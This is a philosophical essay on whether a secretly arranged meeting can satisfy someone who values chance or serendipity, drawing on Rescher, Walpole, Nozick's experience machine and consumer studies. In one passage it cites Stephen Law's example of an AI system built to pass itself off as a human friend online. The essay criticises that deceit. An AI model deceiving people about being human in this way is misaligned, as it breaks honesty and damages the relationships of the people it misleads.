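# Can Valued Chance or Serendipity Be Satisfied When Someone Arranges the Outcome?

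## The question and the ideas it needs

Some people care how a good thing reached them as well as what it is. They are glad to have met a partner by accident or stumbled on a vocation, and they would mind learning that someone had set it up. Can another agent arrange such an outcome and still give these people what they value? Philosophers have mostly addressed parts of this question in work on luck, well-being, free will and divine providence.

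In one example, Ana meets Ben in a bookshop and they fall in love. Years later, she still treasures having met him by accident. An arranger is an agent who knowingly brings about an outcome in another person's life or steers towards it. The example has five versions, in which an arranger may or may not have helped bring about the meeting.

- *Unarranged.* Nobody intended the meeting. Ana and Ben each had their own reasons for being in the shop.
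- *Hidden selection.* An arranger chose Ben for Ana and secretly brought both of them there, say by sending each a voucher that expired that afternoon.
- *Hidden draw.* The arranger listed 100 people who would suit Ana, let a random device pick one, and secretly brought that person to the shop to meet her. The device picked Ben.
- *Shared place.* The arranger opened a reading evening for strangers at the shop and picked no pair. Ana and Ben both came and got talking.
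- *Agreed selection.* Everything happened as in hidden selection, except that Ana had once agreed that a friend might do this without telling her when.

In all five cases Ben is the same man, the love is real, and Ana believes the meeting was an accident. If she has lost anything because of an arranger, the loss must lie in how the meeting came about. Hidden selection and hidden draw involve the same secrecy and differ only in how Ben was chosen, by a person's judgement or by a random device. Agreed selection adds Ana's consent. In shared place, the arranger wanted strangers to meet but did not aim to bring these two together.

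### Chance, luck and fortune

Philosophers use "chance" to mean objective probability, which belongs to the world and not to anybody's state of information. Whether something happened by chance depends on the process that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* illustrates this with two coins that both show heads, one that someone tossed and one that someone placed heads up. Only the tossed coin landed heads by chance. A person who enters the room afterwards cannot tell whether a coin was tossed or placed. Similarly, a bystander in the bookshop who watched two strangers at a shelf could not tell which of the five versions was happening.

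When a person knows the chance of an event, their degree of belief in it should match that chance. The philosopher David Lewis formulated this as the Principal Principle, C(p | Ch(p) = x) = x, where C is a reasonable person's initial degree of belief and Ch is the chance. For example, someone who knows only that an event has a one in four chance of happening should believe to degree one quarter that it will happen. In hidden selection, Ana did not know the chance of meeting Ben that afternoon. She would have put the probability near zero, while an arranger with a reliable plan would have put it near one and been closer to the truth.

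Luck brings in the person whom the event touches. For Rescher (1994), in *Luck and the Enigmas of Fate*, luck is a matter of things going well or ill for someone who could not securely foresee or control the outcome. Among his instances are the chance encounters that lead to marriage. He has also proposed a measure, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* gives as

Luck = S × (1 − Prob[E]),

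where S is how much the event E matters to the person. If a meeting matters to the extent of 10 units, it carries 9.9 units of luck when its probability was one in a hundred and only half a unit when its probability was 95 per cent.

Some cases are hard to explain if luck is measured by objective probability. Suppose billions of mercenaries are hunting one very skilled fighter. Each attempt is almost sure to fail, but with so many attempts one will probably succeed, and eventually one does, by a fluke. Her death was probable, but it was still bad luck. Cases like this have led some philosophers, including Broncano-Berrocal, to define luck by lack of control. On his account, a woman who wins a lottery that someone secretly rigged in her favour is lucky, because she could not influence the result. On the probability measure, she had hardly any luck, because the rigging made her win almost certain.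 Her position is close to Ana's in hidden selection.

Rescher's essay can support both answers. He writes that a traveller at a fork with three roads and no idea which is right will be lucky to choose correctly, although where the roads lead is not a matter of chance. In this case ignorance is enough for luck, and Ana was ignorant. Elsewhere he ties luck to accident and contrasts it with design. He argues that a woman who lets a swindler talk her out of her savings is unfortunate but, strictly speaking, not unlucky. If the swindler picked her out of the crowd more or less at random, however, she was unlucky as well. If we replace the swindler with a benefactor, the two versions of the example look much like hidden selection and hidden draw. The parallel is loose, because Rescher denies that the victim was unlucky partly on the grounds that she made a mistake, and Ana made none.

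"Unfortunate but not unlucky" depends on Rescher's distinction between luck and fortune. A person is fortunate if something good happens to her, but lucky only if it happened by chance. A traveller who can afford to fly first class is fortunate, while one whom the airline upgrades from coach for its own convenience is lucky. Rescher uses "fortune" and "fate" for the general conditions of a life, such as family, talents and the times one is born into, and "luck" for the chance events within it. An heir owes the estate to fate and fortune, but it is luck if the money arrives just in time to prevent a bankruptcy. Fate also has an older and stronger sense, in which an event was meant to happen as part of some larger order. Boethius and Aquinas gave the classic accounts of this sense.

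According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broncano-Berrocal and Stoutenburg object to distinguishing luck from fortune because English speakers use the two words interchangeably. They argue that a philosopher who separates them has to say that ordinary speakers are systematically wrong. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the word when Ana calls herself lucky. The distinction still helps to sort the five cases, because Ana is fortunate in all of them and only her luck is in dispute.

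### Serendipity

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a letter to his friend Horace Mann on 28 January 1754, reprinted in *How Horace Walpole coined ‘serendipity’* (2017). He wanted a name for the sort of find he had just made, a link between two Italian families in an old book of Venetian coats of arms. He took the word from a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had passed along the road, because something had eaten the grass only on the left, where it was worse.

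Walpole's definition has three conditions: an accident puts something in the person's way, the person has the wit to see what it means, and the person was not looking for it. He insisted on the third. He seems to have doubted one of his own examples, which he called only "almost" of the kind. His better example was Lord Shaftesbury, who went out to dinner and realised from the way a mother treated her daughter at table that the daughter had secretly married the Duke of York. Later writers used the word more loosely. In 1877 a Dundee newspaper credited serendipity to the man who opens a volume at random and hits on the reference he needs, a case Walpole had ruled out because the man was looking for it.

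Serendipity differs from luck in requiring sagacity. Rescher cites a 1613 lexicon, according to which a lucky result comes from a hidden cause and not from human industry or insight. A lottery winner needs no insight. If Ana's meeting with Ben was serendipitous, she must have contributed something, perhaps by noticing what he was reading and mentioning it instead of walking past.

Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, adds that people can recognise serendipity only in retrospect. She describes two scientists who noticed, at almost the same time, that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy. Both were surprised and curious, but only one followed the observation far enough to make a discovery about cartilage, so only that one had a serendipitous discovery to report. Likewise, people can't recognise a conversation in a bookshop as serendipitous until something comes of it.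 Copeland describes serendipity as an oblique relation between an outcome and the intentions that drove the process. In science, which is her subject, those intentions are the investigators'. Hidden selection involves both Ana's intentions and the arranger's. The love affair is oblique to Ana's reasons for entering the shop, but it is exactly what the arranger intended.

### Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied

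"Satisfied" can describe a person's feeling or the fulfillment of a desire, and much of the argument about arranged chance depends on distinguishing the two. The second sense has nothing to do with feeling. On the standard view, Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is satisfied if the desired state of affairs occurs, even if the person doesn't know of it. Suppose a woman wants her estranged brother to recover from an illness. Her desire is satisfied when he recovers, even if she never finds out. If she believes he has recovered because of a forged letter, but he is in fact dying, she feels satisfied although her desire is not.

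Ana can be in either position. If nobody arranged anything but a jealous friend persuades her that someone did, she will feel cheated even though she has what she wanted. In the versions where the arrangement is hidden from her, she feels entirely content, but whether her desire is satisfied depends on exactly what she desired. The thought experiment of the experience machine, a device that would supply any experience a person likes, relies on the same difference between feeling satisfied and getting what one wanted.

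Satisfying a desire may not be enough to make a person better off. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* raises the question of whether the person must also know, or at least believe, that the desire is satisfied. Someone who answers yes can still hold that the desire itself is about the world. On that view, Ana benefits only if the meeting really came about in the way she values and she is aware that it did.

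Consumer research tends to measure the feeling of serendipity. Kim, Affonso and colleagues (2021), in *Serendipity*, define serendipity in the marketplace as a set of feelings that follows when an experience is positive, unexpected and, in the customer's view, partly due to chance. They found that it raised enjoyment, meaningfulness and willingness to pay. This is good evidence that people like things better when they attribute them to chance, but it doesn't show whether those customers would care if the chance turned out to be staged. Walpole defined the word by how a discovery comes about, so a set of feelings would not have fitted his definition.

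### Valuing chance for its own sake

People can also want chance for different kinds of reason. A thing has instrumental value when it is good as a means to something else, and final value when it is good for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip. Her desire is satisfied, yet she seems no better off. Similarly, Ana may care about chance only because introductions by friends make her stiff and self-conscious. In that case, any meeting that spares her the awkwardness serves her purpose. If she values chance for its own sake, only a chance meeting will give her what she wants.

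The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished being good for its own sake from being good because of what a thing is like in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains. On a traditional view, whatever is good in the first way is also good in the second. That view makes it seem odd to value the bookshop conversation for its own sake because of its origin, since the conversation is the same in itself whoever planned it. Others have supplied examples that support Korsgaard's distinction. Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake, and this would plainly be because of its history. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, cite an original painting as against a copy, a wilderness untouched by humans, and a dress that belonged to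 Princess Diana. They consider the objection that the dress is only a means to a connection with someone its owner admires. They reply that the wish for a connection may well explain how the owner came to value the dress, without making it a mere means in the owner's eyes. If they are right, a person can treasure a meeting for its origin without being confused.

Rescher's case for luck looks more instrumental. He argues that people would hate to live in a luckless world, which he compares to watching the replay of a match when one already knows the score. Uncertainty, he thinks, makes life interesting and leaves room for hope. This argument is persuasive about a future that people can foresee, but it has less force against a secret arranger, because Ana foresees nothing and still feels suspense. Rescher also says that people find a pre-programmed world repugnant, and someone who shares that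 reaction may object to the programme itself, however well hidden it is.

### Why the question is hard

An arranger might know that Ana would be happy with Ben and that she wants to meet her partner by accident. If the arranger does nothing, Ana and Ben could still meet by accident, but in a large city they probably never will. If the arranger brings them together, Ana gets Ben, but her wish to have met him by accident may go unfulfilled. The same act seems to give her the relationship and remove what made her treasure it. A forester who plants a wood that no visitor could tell from wilderness has the same difficulty, because wilderness has to grow without foresters.

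The political theorist Elster (1983) named the general pattern in *States That Are Essentially By-Products*, which argues that some mental and social states can come about only as by-products of actions people take for other ends, because trying to produce these states prevents them. Spontaneity is one of his examples, since a person who tries to be spontaneous fails by trying. If meeting by accident is such a state, arranging it is self-defeating, however skilled or well-meaning the arranger is.

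But Elster's core case is a person working on himself, and someone else arranged Ana's meeting with Ben. She was surprised, had not been looking for him, and spoke to him of her own accord. Whether the arranging spoils the accident depends on what she means by "accident". Her words fit several wishes, and the five versions satisfy different combinations of them.

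## Finding out what a person who values chance wants

An arranger who wants to give Ana what she values must first find out what she means when she says she treasures having met Ben by accident. She could mean at least seven things. Each is a candidate content of her value, or a possible account of what must be true for the value to be satisfied.

- *Felt chance.* Ana wants the experience of surprise and luck.
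- *Unsought find.* She wants to have come upon something good that she neither sought nor foresaw.
- *Coincidence.* She wants the meeting to be an event that no agent intended.
- *Open outcome.* She wants the real probability of the meeting to have been below one, so that it might not have happened.
- *Freedom from control.* She wants no other agent to fix the course of her life.
- *Own discovery.* She wants the love affair to have come about partly through her own noticing and acting.
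- *Fate.* She wants the meeting to have been meant to be, as part of some larger order.

If Ana wants only felt chance, having a certain experience is enough to satisfy her desire. The other things she might want depend on how the meeting came about, whatever she feels about it. A person can want several of these things at once, even when they conflict. For example, people say "by pure accident" and "meant to be" about the same marriage, but if God meant Ana and Ben to meet, then somebody intended the meeting and it was not a coincidence.

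The table shows which versions of the meeting satisfy which contents, provided that Ana never learns of an arranger.

| | Unarranged | Hidden selection | Hidden draw | Shared place | Agreed selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt chance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unsought find | yes | yes | yes | yes, unless she came to meet someone | doubtful |
| Coincidence | yes | no | doubtful | yes | no |
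| Open outcome | yes | barely | yes | yes | barely |
| Freedom from control | yes | no | no | yes | doubtful |
| Own discovery | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fate | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Some of these entries are debatable. In the hidden draw, nobody chose Ben, but the arranger did intend the meeting once the device had picked him. In the agreed selection, Ana partly sought the find by agreeing to the plan, and it is unclear whether a plan she authorised counts as control by someone else. "Barely" means that the plan was reliable but could still have failed if a voucher had been lost in the post.

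Hidden selection works better than one might expect. A person who wants the feeling of chance, an unsought find or her own discovery can have it if the arranger stays out of sight and lets her do the talking. Hidden selection doesn't satisfy people who want coincidence, an open outcome or freedom from control.

### Comparing cases in pairs

To find out what Ana values about having met Ben by chance, we can describe two cases that differ in one feature and ask which she would rather have been true of her life. Ben, their love and everything that followed are the same in both cases, so if she prefers one, she cares about the feature that differs. Asking her outright is not much use, because she will say she likes that they met by accident.

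She should answer twice. The first time, she supposes that she will never find out whether the meeting happened by chance or was arranged. Her experience is the same either way, so any preference she has must be about what actually happened. The second time, she supposes that she learns the truth ten years later, and says whether it would change her view of the meeting or only upset her for a while. Someone who has no preference the first time but dreads learning the truth the second time probably wants the feeling of chance and would rather nobody told her.

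Economists have used a similar method on a related question. People often want to decide things for themselves, which could be because they enjoy choosing, like having power over others, or dislike interference. *Decision Rights*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, reports a laboratory experiment that measured these three motives separately. Dislike of interference explained the participants' behaviour best. People with any of the three motives would have said yes if simply asked whether they liked to decide for themselves.

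Anger at a deception is easy to mistake for disappointment that an event was not an accident. If Ana learns that her best friend sent the vouchers, she may be hurt mainly because her friend kept a secret from her for years, and she might be just as hurt by a secret that had nothing to do with chance. To separate the two reactions, we can suppose that the arranger was someone she never relied on, such as a stranger who has since died, or that the friend has explained everything and Ana has wholly forgiven her. If Ana still feels that something is missing after forgiving her friend, lost trust cannot be the whole explanation, because forgiveness can restore trust but cannot turn a planned meeting into an accident.

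In surveys on the experience machine, people's answers depend on which life the question presents as their own, so it is wise to present each pair twice, once as if Ana's meeting had been unarranged and once as if it had been planned. If an arranger asks Ana such questions the week before sending the vouchers, she will guess the plan. It would be better to ask what she thinks of another couple's story.

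### Five questions for Ana

Here is how the procedure might go, with answers that Ana could plausibly give.

1. *Would she rather have had the unarranged meeting or hidden selection, if she could never find out which it was?* She prefers the unarranged meeting. So felt chance is not all she wants, and neither is an unsought find, because hidden selection gives her both. Had she shrugged, the arranger could have stopped here. But these two cases differ in several ways at once, and the other questions take the differences apart.

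2. *Would hidden selection have been better if she had agreed to it beforehand?* She would be less angry, she says, but she would still be a little sorry. Part of her objection was to the secrecy, and part of it was not.

3. *Would hidden draw have been better than hidden selection?* Only the way of choosing Ben differs. Ana can't see that a random device would have improved matters, so an open outcome is probably not what she is after.

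4. *Suppose a friend once recommended the bookshop to Ben, and months later he ran into Ana there. Does it matter whether the friend was hoping for this or was only thinking of the poetry shelves?* The recommendation had the same effect either way, and the friend controlled almost nothing. The cases differ only in whether anyone intended the meeting. A person who wants coincidence will prefer the friend who was thinking of poetry. Ana finds the hopeful friend rather sweet.

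5. *Would she mind if the bookseller had introduced them, instead of her remarking on the book in Ben's hand?* Neither case has an arranger in it. She would mind quite a lot, so her own discovery matters to her.

Ana began by praising accident, but she turns out to want freedom from control and a part of her own in what happened. Another woman might describe her marriage in the same words but give the opposite answer to the fourth question, because she wants coincidence. For her, even the hopeful friend would have spoiled it a little. None of the five questions covers fate. To find out whether fate matters to her, one has to ask whether she would be sorry to learn that there was no larger order behind the meeting.

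### Reasons for valuing chance itself

People who are unsure of their answers may find it easier to say why chance matters to them. Philosophers have offered several reasons, some of which concern only what the person herself can foresee and control. An arranger who stays hidden doesn't change what she can foresee or control.

Rescher bases his case for luck on human nature. He argues that evolution fitted people to a world whose future is mostly hidden from them, and that they have come to need suspense and novelty. He thinks few punishments would be worse than giving someone a timetable of the main events of their life, because they would suffer each misfortune in advance and enjoy each triumph less. In his view, though, people do best in a "halfway house", a world predictable enough to manage and unpredictable enough to be interesting, rather than in one with as much chance as possible.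 Even when they seek surprise, they like it within limits, which is why they read detective stories, where they know the genre but not the ending.

Rescher's example of the detective story is awkward for anyone who wants to use him against arrangers, because the author settled the ending before the reader opened the book, and the reader still has all the suspense that Rescher asks for. His example of a game between two evenly matched teams supports the case against arrangers. Spectators who learn that someone fixed the game will feel cheated, although their suspense was real, because they wanted an actual contest as well as the excitement of one. The pre-programmed world that Rescher finds repugnant is both settled in advance and discernible in advance, so his discussion does not show which of the two he minds.

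The philosopher Michael Sandel gives a reason that concerns character. *What's Wrong with Enhancement* asks what would be wrong with choosing a child's sex, height or eye colour if the technique were safe and fair and harmed no embryos. Sandel objects to the parents' drive to master something they ought to receive as a gift. He does not think they would be taking a choice away from the child, since no child chooses its own eye colour. He calls the attitude they would lose "the openness to the unbidden", a phrase from the ethicist William May, and believes it teaches parents humility and sympathy. May had contrasted accepting love, which affirms the child as it is, with transforming love, which seeks to improve the child's lot and which ambitious parents carry too far.

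Something similar may be true of love between adults. A woman who lists what she wants in a husband and screens candidates against the list resembles the designing parent, while one who falls into conversation with a stranger doesn't. Even in hidden selection, Ana is like the second woman, because she specified nothing and took Ben as she found him. If anyone there has the vice Sandel describes, it is the arranger, who treated Ana's love life as material to be shaped. Sandel's argument may give a reason to think worse of the arranger, but it has not yet shown that Ana missed anything.

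The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), who rejects Sandel's conclusion, distinguishes two kinds of unbidden event in *Mastery Without Mystery*. When a speaker cancels at the last moment, the cancellation is unbidden relative to the organisers, even though the speaker chose it. An event is absolutely unbidden if it occurs independently of anyone's agency. Neither kind has to be random or surprising. The sunrise, for example, is unbidden but predictable. In hidden selection, the meeting is unbidden relative to Ana and Ben, but it is not absolutely unbidden because the arranger brought it about.

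The relative kind seems to be enough for humility. As Kahane points out, people learn that the world resists their will whenever they run up against the wills of others. A spoiled child whose every wish is granted at once may lose sight of this, but Ana is in no such danger. Kahane gives one reason to care about the absolute kind, suggesting that people fully appreciate something outside themselves only when they face an impersonal universe without purposes. Someone who feels this way about her own life might want part of it to have happened without anyone intending it, and an arranger would take that away from her. Strictly, though, no human meeting is absolutely unbidden, because Ana and Ben each decided to go into the shop. The most she can ask for is coincidence, meaning that nobody made a decision in order to bring the meeting about.

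Another good test is how a person reacts to a religious practice Kahane describes. The Moravian Church, an evangelical Protestant movement, once drew lots to decide whether a couple should marry. Its members believed that the lots expressed God's good will, so they did not think they were leaving the marriage to chance. Someone who finds this attractive probably wants fate, while someone who would welcome the lottery only if nobody controlled the result wants an open outcome or coincidence.

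He also has two arguments against protecting the unbidden. The first is that we should try to bring about what matters, since leaving it to chance suggests that we don't care. This is sensible advice if only the result counts, but it doesn't apply to someone who also cares about the origin. Such a person can refuse an arranged outcome without being indifferent to it, just as a collector can refuse a perfect copy of a painting and still care about the painting. The second argument is that acting to preserve the unbidden is itself an exercise of mastery and so partly defeats itself. An arranger who could have brought Ana and Ben together, but holds back so that Ana can meet him by accident, is in roughly this position. The paradox is mild here, though, because the arranger ensures only that nobody plans the meeting and does not determine whether it happens.

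According to *Lucky Idiots and Incompetent Villains* (Stevenson, 2024), a popular view about meaning in life holds that a state of affairs gives a life no meaning if it came about mainly by luck and not through what the person did. Ana treasures the accident, but on this view the part of the story worth treasuring is that she noticed the book and spoke. Anyone who finds the view convincing has a reason to want their own discovery and little reason to want coincidence. Stevenson rejects the view and argues that lives can be meaningful even when the relevant results are mostly luck.

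### Novelty, fun and relief from choosing

Perhaps nobody values chance for its own sake. People get tired of choosing and bored with what they would have chosen, and chance is an easy way to get something else. If that is its only appeal, an arranger who supplies variety and spares people the effort of choosing has given them everything they wanted. The best-known relevant experiments are by Kim and colleagues, who studied feelings of serendipity among customers.

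The researchers began with people who subscribed to services that send out boxes of products. According to Neuroscience Of's *The Untapped Power of Serendipity in Consumer Psychology*, customers found products they had not chosen more meaningful than products they had, even after the researchers allowed for price, product type and perceived quality. They were also more willing to extend the subscription. Relief from choosing could have explained this, so in the next study some participants simply looked at a painting, some chose one, and some unexpectedly received one that had been chosen for them. The last group enjoyed the painting more than the people who simply looked. Since neither group had to choose, relief from choosing can't explain the whole effect, though novelty or surprise still might. The effect appeared only for paintings that people liked anyway.

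Other studies compared a film or song delivered at random with one the customer chose. *Delivering Serendipity*, Weingarden's press release on the research, reports that people enjoyed the item more when it seemed to arrive at random. They also enjoyed a film trailer more when the researchers described it as a random pick from 100 options rather than from 10. Luck on Rescher's measure rises only slightly between the two, from 0.9 × S to 0.99 × S, where S is how much the trailer matters. The probability of getting the trailer was below one with either list, so a person who cared only about that would have had no reason to prefer the longer one. The longer list probably made the pick feel more random.

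The effect had limits. When an encounter was unpleasant, attributing it to chance made it seem worse. In a study with music meant to help concentration, participants who were taught which features of a song help people concentrate no longer enjoyed a random song more than one they had chosen. Weingarden writes that learning a marketer was behind the selection decreased both serendipity and enjoyment. Kim and colleagues state more strongly in their abstract that the strategy is not effective when marketers plan the encounter to target customers.

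Some of the chance was staged. The researchers had selected the set of films and songs beforehand, and two of them, Durante and Laran, write in *Serendipity enhances consumer satisfaction* that an item which appeared to arrive at random was delivered "from behind a virtual curtain". They also advise companies not to tell customers that a product was selected for them. The participants were therefore in much the same position as Ana in hidden selection, and they enjoyed themselves.

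So an arranger can produce the feeling of chance, and can lose it by being found out. But this doesn't show that people value the feeling itself, because other accounts of what they want predict the same results. Someone who wants coincidence will be pleased while she believes that nobody planned the encounter and disappointed when she learns that somebody did. So will someone who wants freedom from control, or someone who merely dislikes being watched by a company. The experiments varied what people believed and measured how much they enjoyed themselves. To tell these desires apart, researchers would have to hold belief fixed and vary the facts, as the paired cases do, and ask people which facts they prefer. They could also ask participants beforehand whether they would want to know if a supposedly random pick had been staged, since people who want only the feeling should say no.

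Telling people that an outcome was arranged does not always spoil their pleasure in it. Fulmer and Reich (2022), in *How Selection Can Beget Fun*, showed 10,293 Facebook users an advertisement for a humorous article about chocolate and Nobel Prizes. One version said that a university laboratory had chosen the article to promote, and the other that the laboratory had chosen it by spinning a wheel. The wheel version drew clicks from 3.4 per cent of those who saw it, compared with 2.5 per cent for the other. In further experiments, people thought a company that spun a wheel was more fun, and for that reason they liked its sweets and toys better, though not its practical products. The preference persisted when people met the same method again six months later, so novelty is unlikely to explain it. These people liked the product more even though they knew a company had set up the draw, whereas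 customers who learned that a marketer had targeted them liked the product less. The two sets of studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that people object more to someone picking something out for them than to someone merely arranging a draw.

There seems to be no direct replication of the experiments by Kim and colleagues, and one related study found the opposite. Liang, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Serendipity in an Encounter on Purchase Intention of Unexpected Products*, asked 169 business students in China to imagine going to send a parcel with their usual delivery company. Half imagined coming across a new company on the way. On a seven-point scale, these students rated their intention to use the new company at 5.35 on average, while the others rated their intention to use the usual one at 6.03. The researchers attribute the result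 to perceived risk, but acknowledge that it could reflect a difference between brands, which they tried to remove in a second study. A parcel service is also a practical purchase, and Fulmer and Reich found no liking for chance in purchases of that kind. Neither result is strong evidence about marriage, where people want both delight and reliability.

An apparent taste for chance may also be a taste for fate. Before leading the serendipity experiments, Aekyoung Kim worked with Donnel Briley on products that turn up in unlikely places. Neuroscience Of's *How Does Happenstance Influence Consumer Psychology?* describes their studies. The pair offered postcards to 100 people, half outside a post office and half outside a cafeteria, and those at the cafeteria took more. In a later study with 143 participants, those most inclined to look for meaning in events rated a poem more highly when they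 came across it unexpectedly. In another, 153 people read an article that either encouraged or discouraged the search for meaning in random events, and those it encouraged became more attached to an unexpected mug. Kim and Briley's explanation is that a surprising find lets people think it was "meant for me". A customer who thinks this enjoys the surprise because she doubts that it was mere chance.

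Recent research has mostly refined the measurement of the feeling. Binst's *What Is Serendipity?* (2025) draws on interviews to define the experience as an unintended encounter with content that feels fortuitous, refreshing and enriching. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) offers a questionnaire for it. *RecField* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the contents. Participants arranged films on a screen, with or without a feature that recommended more. The feature made no significant difference to how serendipitous they found the system as a whole. Films that people added from the recommendations scored slightly higher as unexpected recommendations and slightly lower as unexpected discoveries, which is what one would expect if people can tell a surprise they are given from one they find for themselves.

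## Whether believing it was chance is enough

If Ana wants only to feel that something happened by chance, a hidden arranger can give her everything she wants, but she may value more than the feeling. The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the experience machine, a thought experiment, to test whether anything matters to us besides how our lives feel.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives its users any experience they like. Neuropsychologists stimulate a user's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library, but inside the tank she believes everything is real. Other people can plug in too, so she need not stay out to look after them. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life,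 and he expected us to refuse.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. And the machine limits them to a world that other people made, with no contact with anything deeper. Nozick then imagined other machines that would supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn users into whoever they wished to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result they would have produced themselves. He found these machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them.

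He returned to the subject in 1989 and closed some loopholes. Friendly beings from another galaxy now provide the machine, and users can program the rest of their lives all at once. They forget that they plugged in, so the knowledge cannot spoil their pleasure, and an optional random device can supply uncertainty. He also argued, without any science fiction, that we would not wish our children a happy life that depended entirely on deceptions they would never detect, in which critics only pretended to admire their art and a seemingly faithful partner had secret affairs. He argued that a person in this position wants to be loved and is pleased because he thinks he is, rather than merely enjoying the thought.

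The same could apply to Ana's pleasure in the accident. If she wants it to be true that they met by chance, hidden selection doesn't give her that, however content she is.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, gives a simple version: hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for a person, but it would not be best, so hedonism is false. Other philosophers start from the fact that most people say they would refuse to plug in. That cannot prove that contact with reality is good for us. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people also value wealth, and it doesn't follow that everyone should. The article therefore favors reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation.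 It runs as follows, with a first step spelled out by Weijers and Nicholls (2018) in *Freebie Problem*.

1. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, say they would rather live in reality than in the machine.
2. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that reality really is good for people for its own sake.

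Whether hidden selection satisfies Ana's value depends only on something like the second step, applied to her. The third step concerns what is good for her, and some well-known criticisms affect only that step. For example, Roger Crisp suggests that early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive and so left more descendants. If he is right, our feeling that reality is good for us may be a product of natural selection and no guide to the truth. But Ana would still want a real accident, just as people still want sugar after learning why they like it.

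### What is real in hidden selection

Ana has most of what the machine's users lack. Ben exists and loves her back, and they really did stand at the same shelf. Nozick's first two reasons for refusing hardly apply, because Ana did start the conversation, and if that took courage, she was brave. His third reason applies a little, because somebody else constructed one afternoon of her life.

The result machine is the closest of Nozick's machines to an arranger, because its results are real and the only complaint is that the user didn't produce them. But the arranger produced much less than the machine would. The vouchers brought Ana and Ben into a shop, and everything after that was up to them.

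Some of the usual worries about the machine don't apply to Ana. She need not fear that a machine will break down or cut her off from her family. Some philosophers have worried that erasing the memory of plugging in might end the user's consciousness and replace it with someone else's, but nobody alters Ana's memory. If she objects to hidden selection, then, her objection can't be to the machine's physical apparatus.

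But the intuition against the machine may also weaken when so little is false. Ana has exactly the same experiences in the unarranged meeting and in hidden selection. Bramble is convinced that plugging in halfway through life would not be best for a person, but he finds it much more plausible that two lives that feel identical from birth to death are equally good, even if only one is in touch with reality. So a person could immediately refuse the machine and yet not mind hidden selection, without contradicting herself.

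### How much one false belief can cost

In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has lived since birth on a television set, surrounded by actors who play his friends and family. He doesn't know this, and for years he is happy. The philosopher Stephen Law, in an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, compares him with an imaginary twin who lives in a similar but real town with a wife who adores him. Truman's wife is an actress who rather resents the job. The two lives feel the same from the inside, but Law thinks the twin's is far better.

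Truman is wrong about nearly everyone he cares about, while Ana is wrong about one afternoon. But how much a person loses by being wrong depends on how much of what they care about rests on their false beliefs, not on how many false beliefs they have. Someone who is wrong about how many spoons are in the kitchen drawer has lost nothing. Law also considers a person who makes friends online with an AI system designed to pass for a human being. He thinks this person has wasted their time even if they never discover the deceit. They too have made just one basic mistake, believing that there was a human being at the other end, but without one there was no friendship of the kind they thought they had.

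Ana's marriage depends little on how it began. If she tells the story once a year at dinner and otherwise thinks about Ben, wrongly believing they met by chance does her little harm. The mistake does more harm if she took the meeting as proof that life would provide for her and gave up a secure job because of that.

Maintaining the belief may also require further deception. For Ana to go on thinking that nobody planned the meeting, she must also think that the voucher was an ordinary promotion and that her friend was surprised to hear about Ben. If the arranger later tells Ben, now her husband, he will have to play along whenever she tells the story, as the people around Truman do in *The Truman Show*. An arranger who wants to limit the deception should not tell anyone, especially Ben.

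We can put rough figures on this using a version of hedonism, due to Fred Feldman, that Bramble describes. On this theory, a pleasure adds more to a person's life if she takes it in something true. Suppose that pleasure in a falsehood counts for half, and that Ana gets 100 units of pleasure from her life with Ben, 95 from Ben himself and 5 from having met him by accident. Under hidden selection, her life with him is worth 95 + (0.5 × 5) = 97.5 units, compared with 100 if nobody arranged the meeting. If Truman takes 90 of his 100 units in friendships and a marriage that don't exist, his life is worth only 10 + (0.5 × 90) = 55. The numbers are invented, but the difference in scale seems right.

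A person can care about the truth without caring about it more than anything else. Law grants that a pleasant fake life might be preferable to a very unpleasant real one. Similarly, a woman who wants a chance meeting might still choose an arranged one with Ben over a life without him. An arranger who knows this about her has a good reason to send the vouchers, even though they won't satisfy her wish for a chance meeting.

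### Lying, staging, silence and consent

An arranger can leave Ana with a false belief in several ways. He lies if she asks whether he had anything to do with the meeting and he says no. He stages the accident if he makes the voucher look like one the shop sent to thousands of customers, so that she draws the wrong conclusion for herself. He is merely silent if he sends a plain voucher without saying why.

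These differences affect how badly he has treated her. A liar breaks Ana's trust directly. A stager fakes the evidence but lets her draw the conclusion herself. The silent arranger has the best defence, since people don't owe each other an account of everything they do, but he can't rely on it for long, because couples talk about how they met. If Ana eventually asks him outright, he has to tell her or lie.

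None of this affects whether the meeting was an accident. If it matters that nobody intended the meeting, then arranging it spoils it, whether the arranger lies or stays silent.

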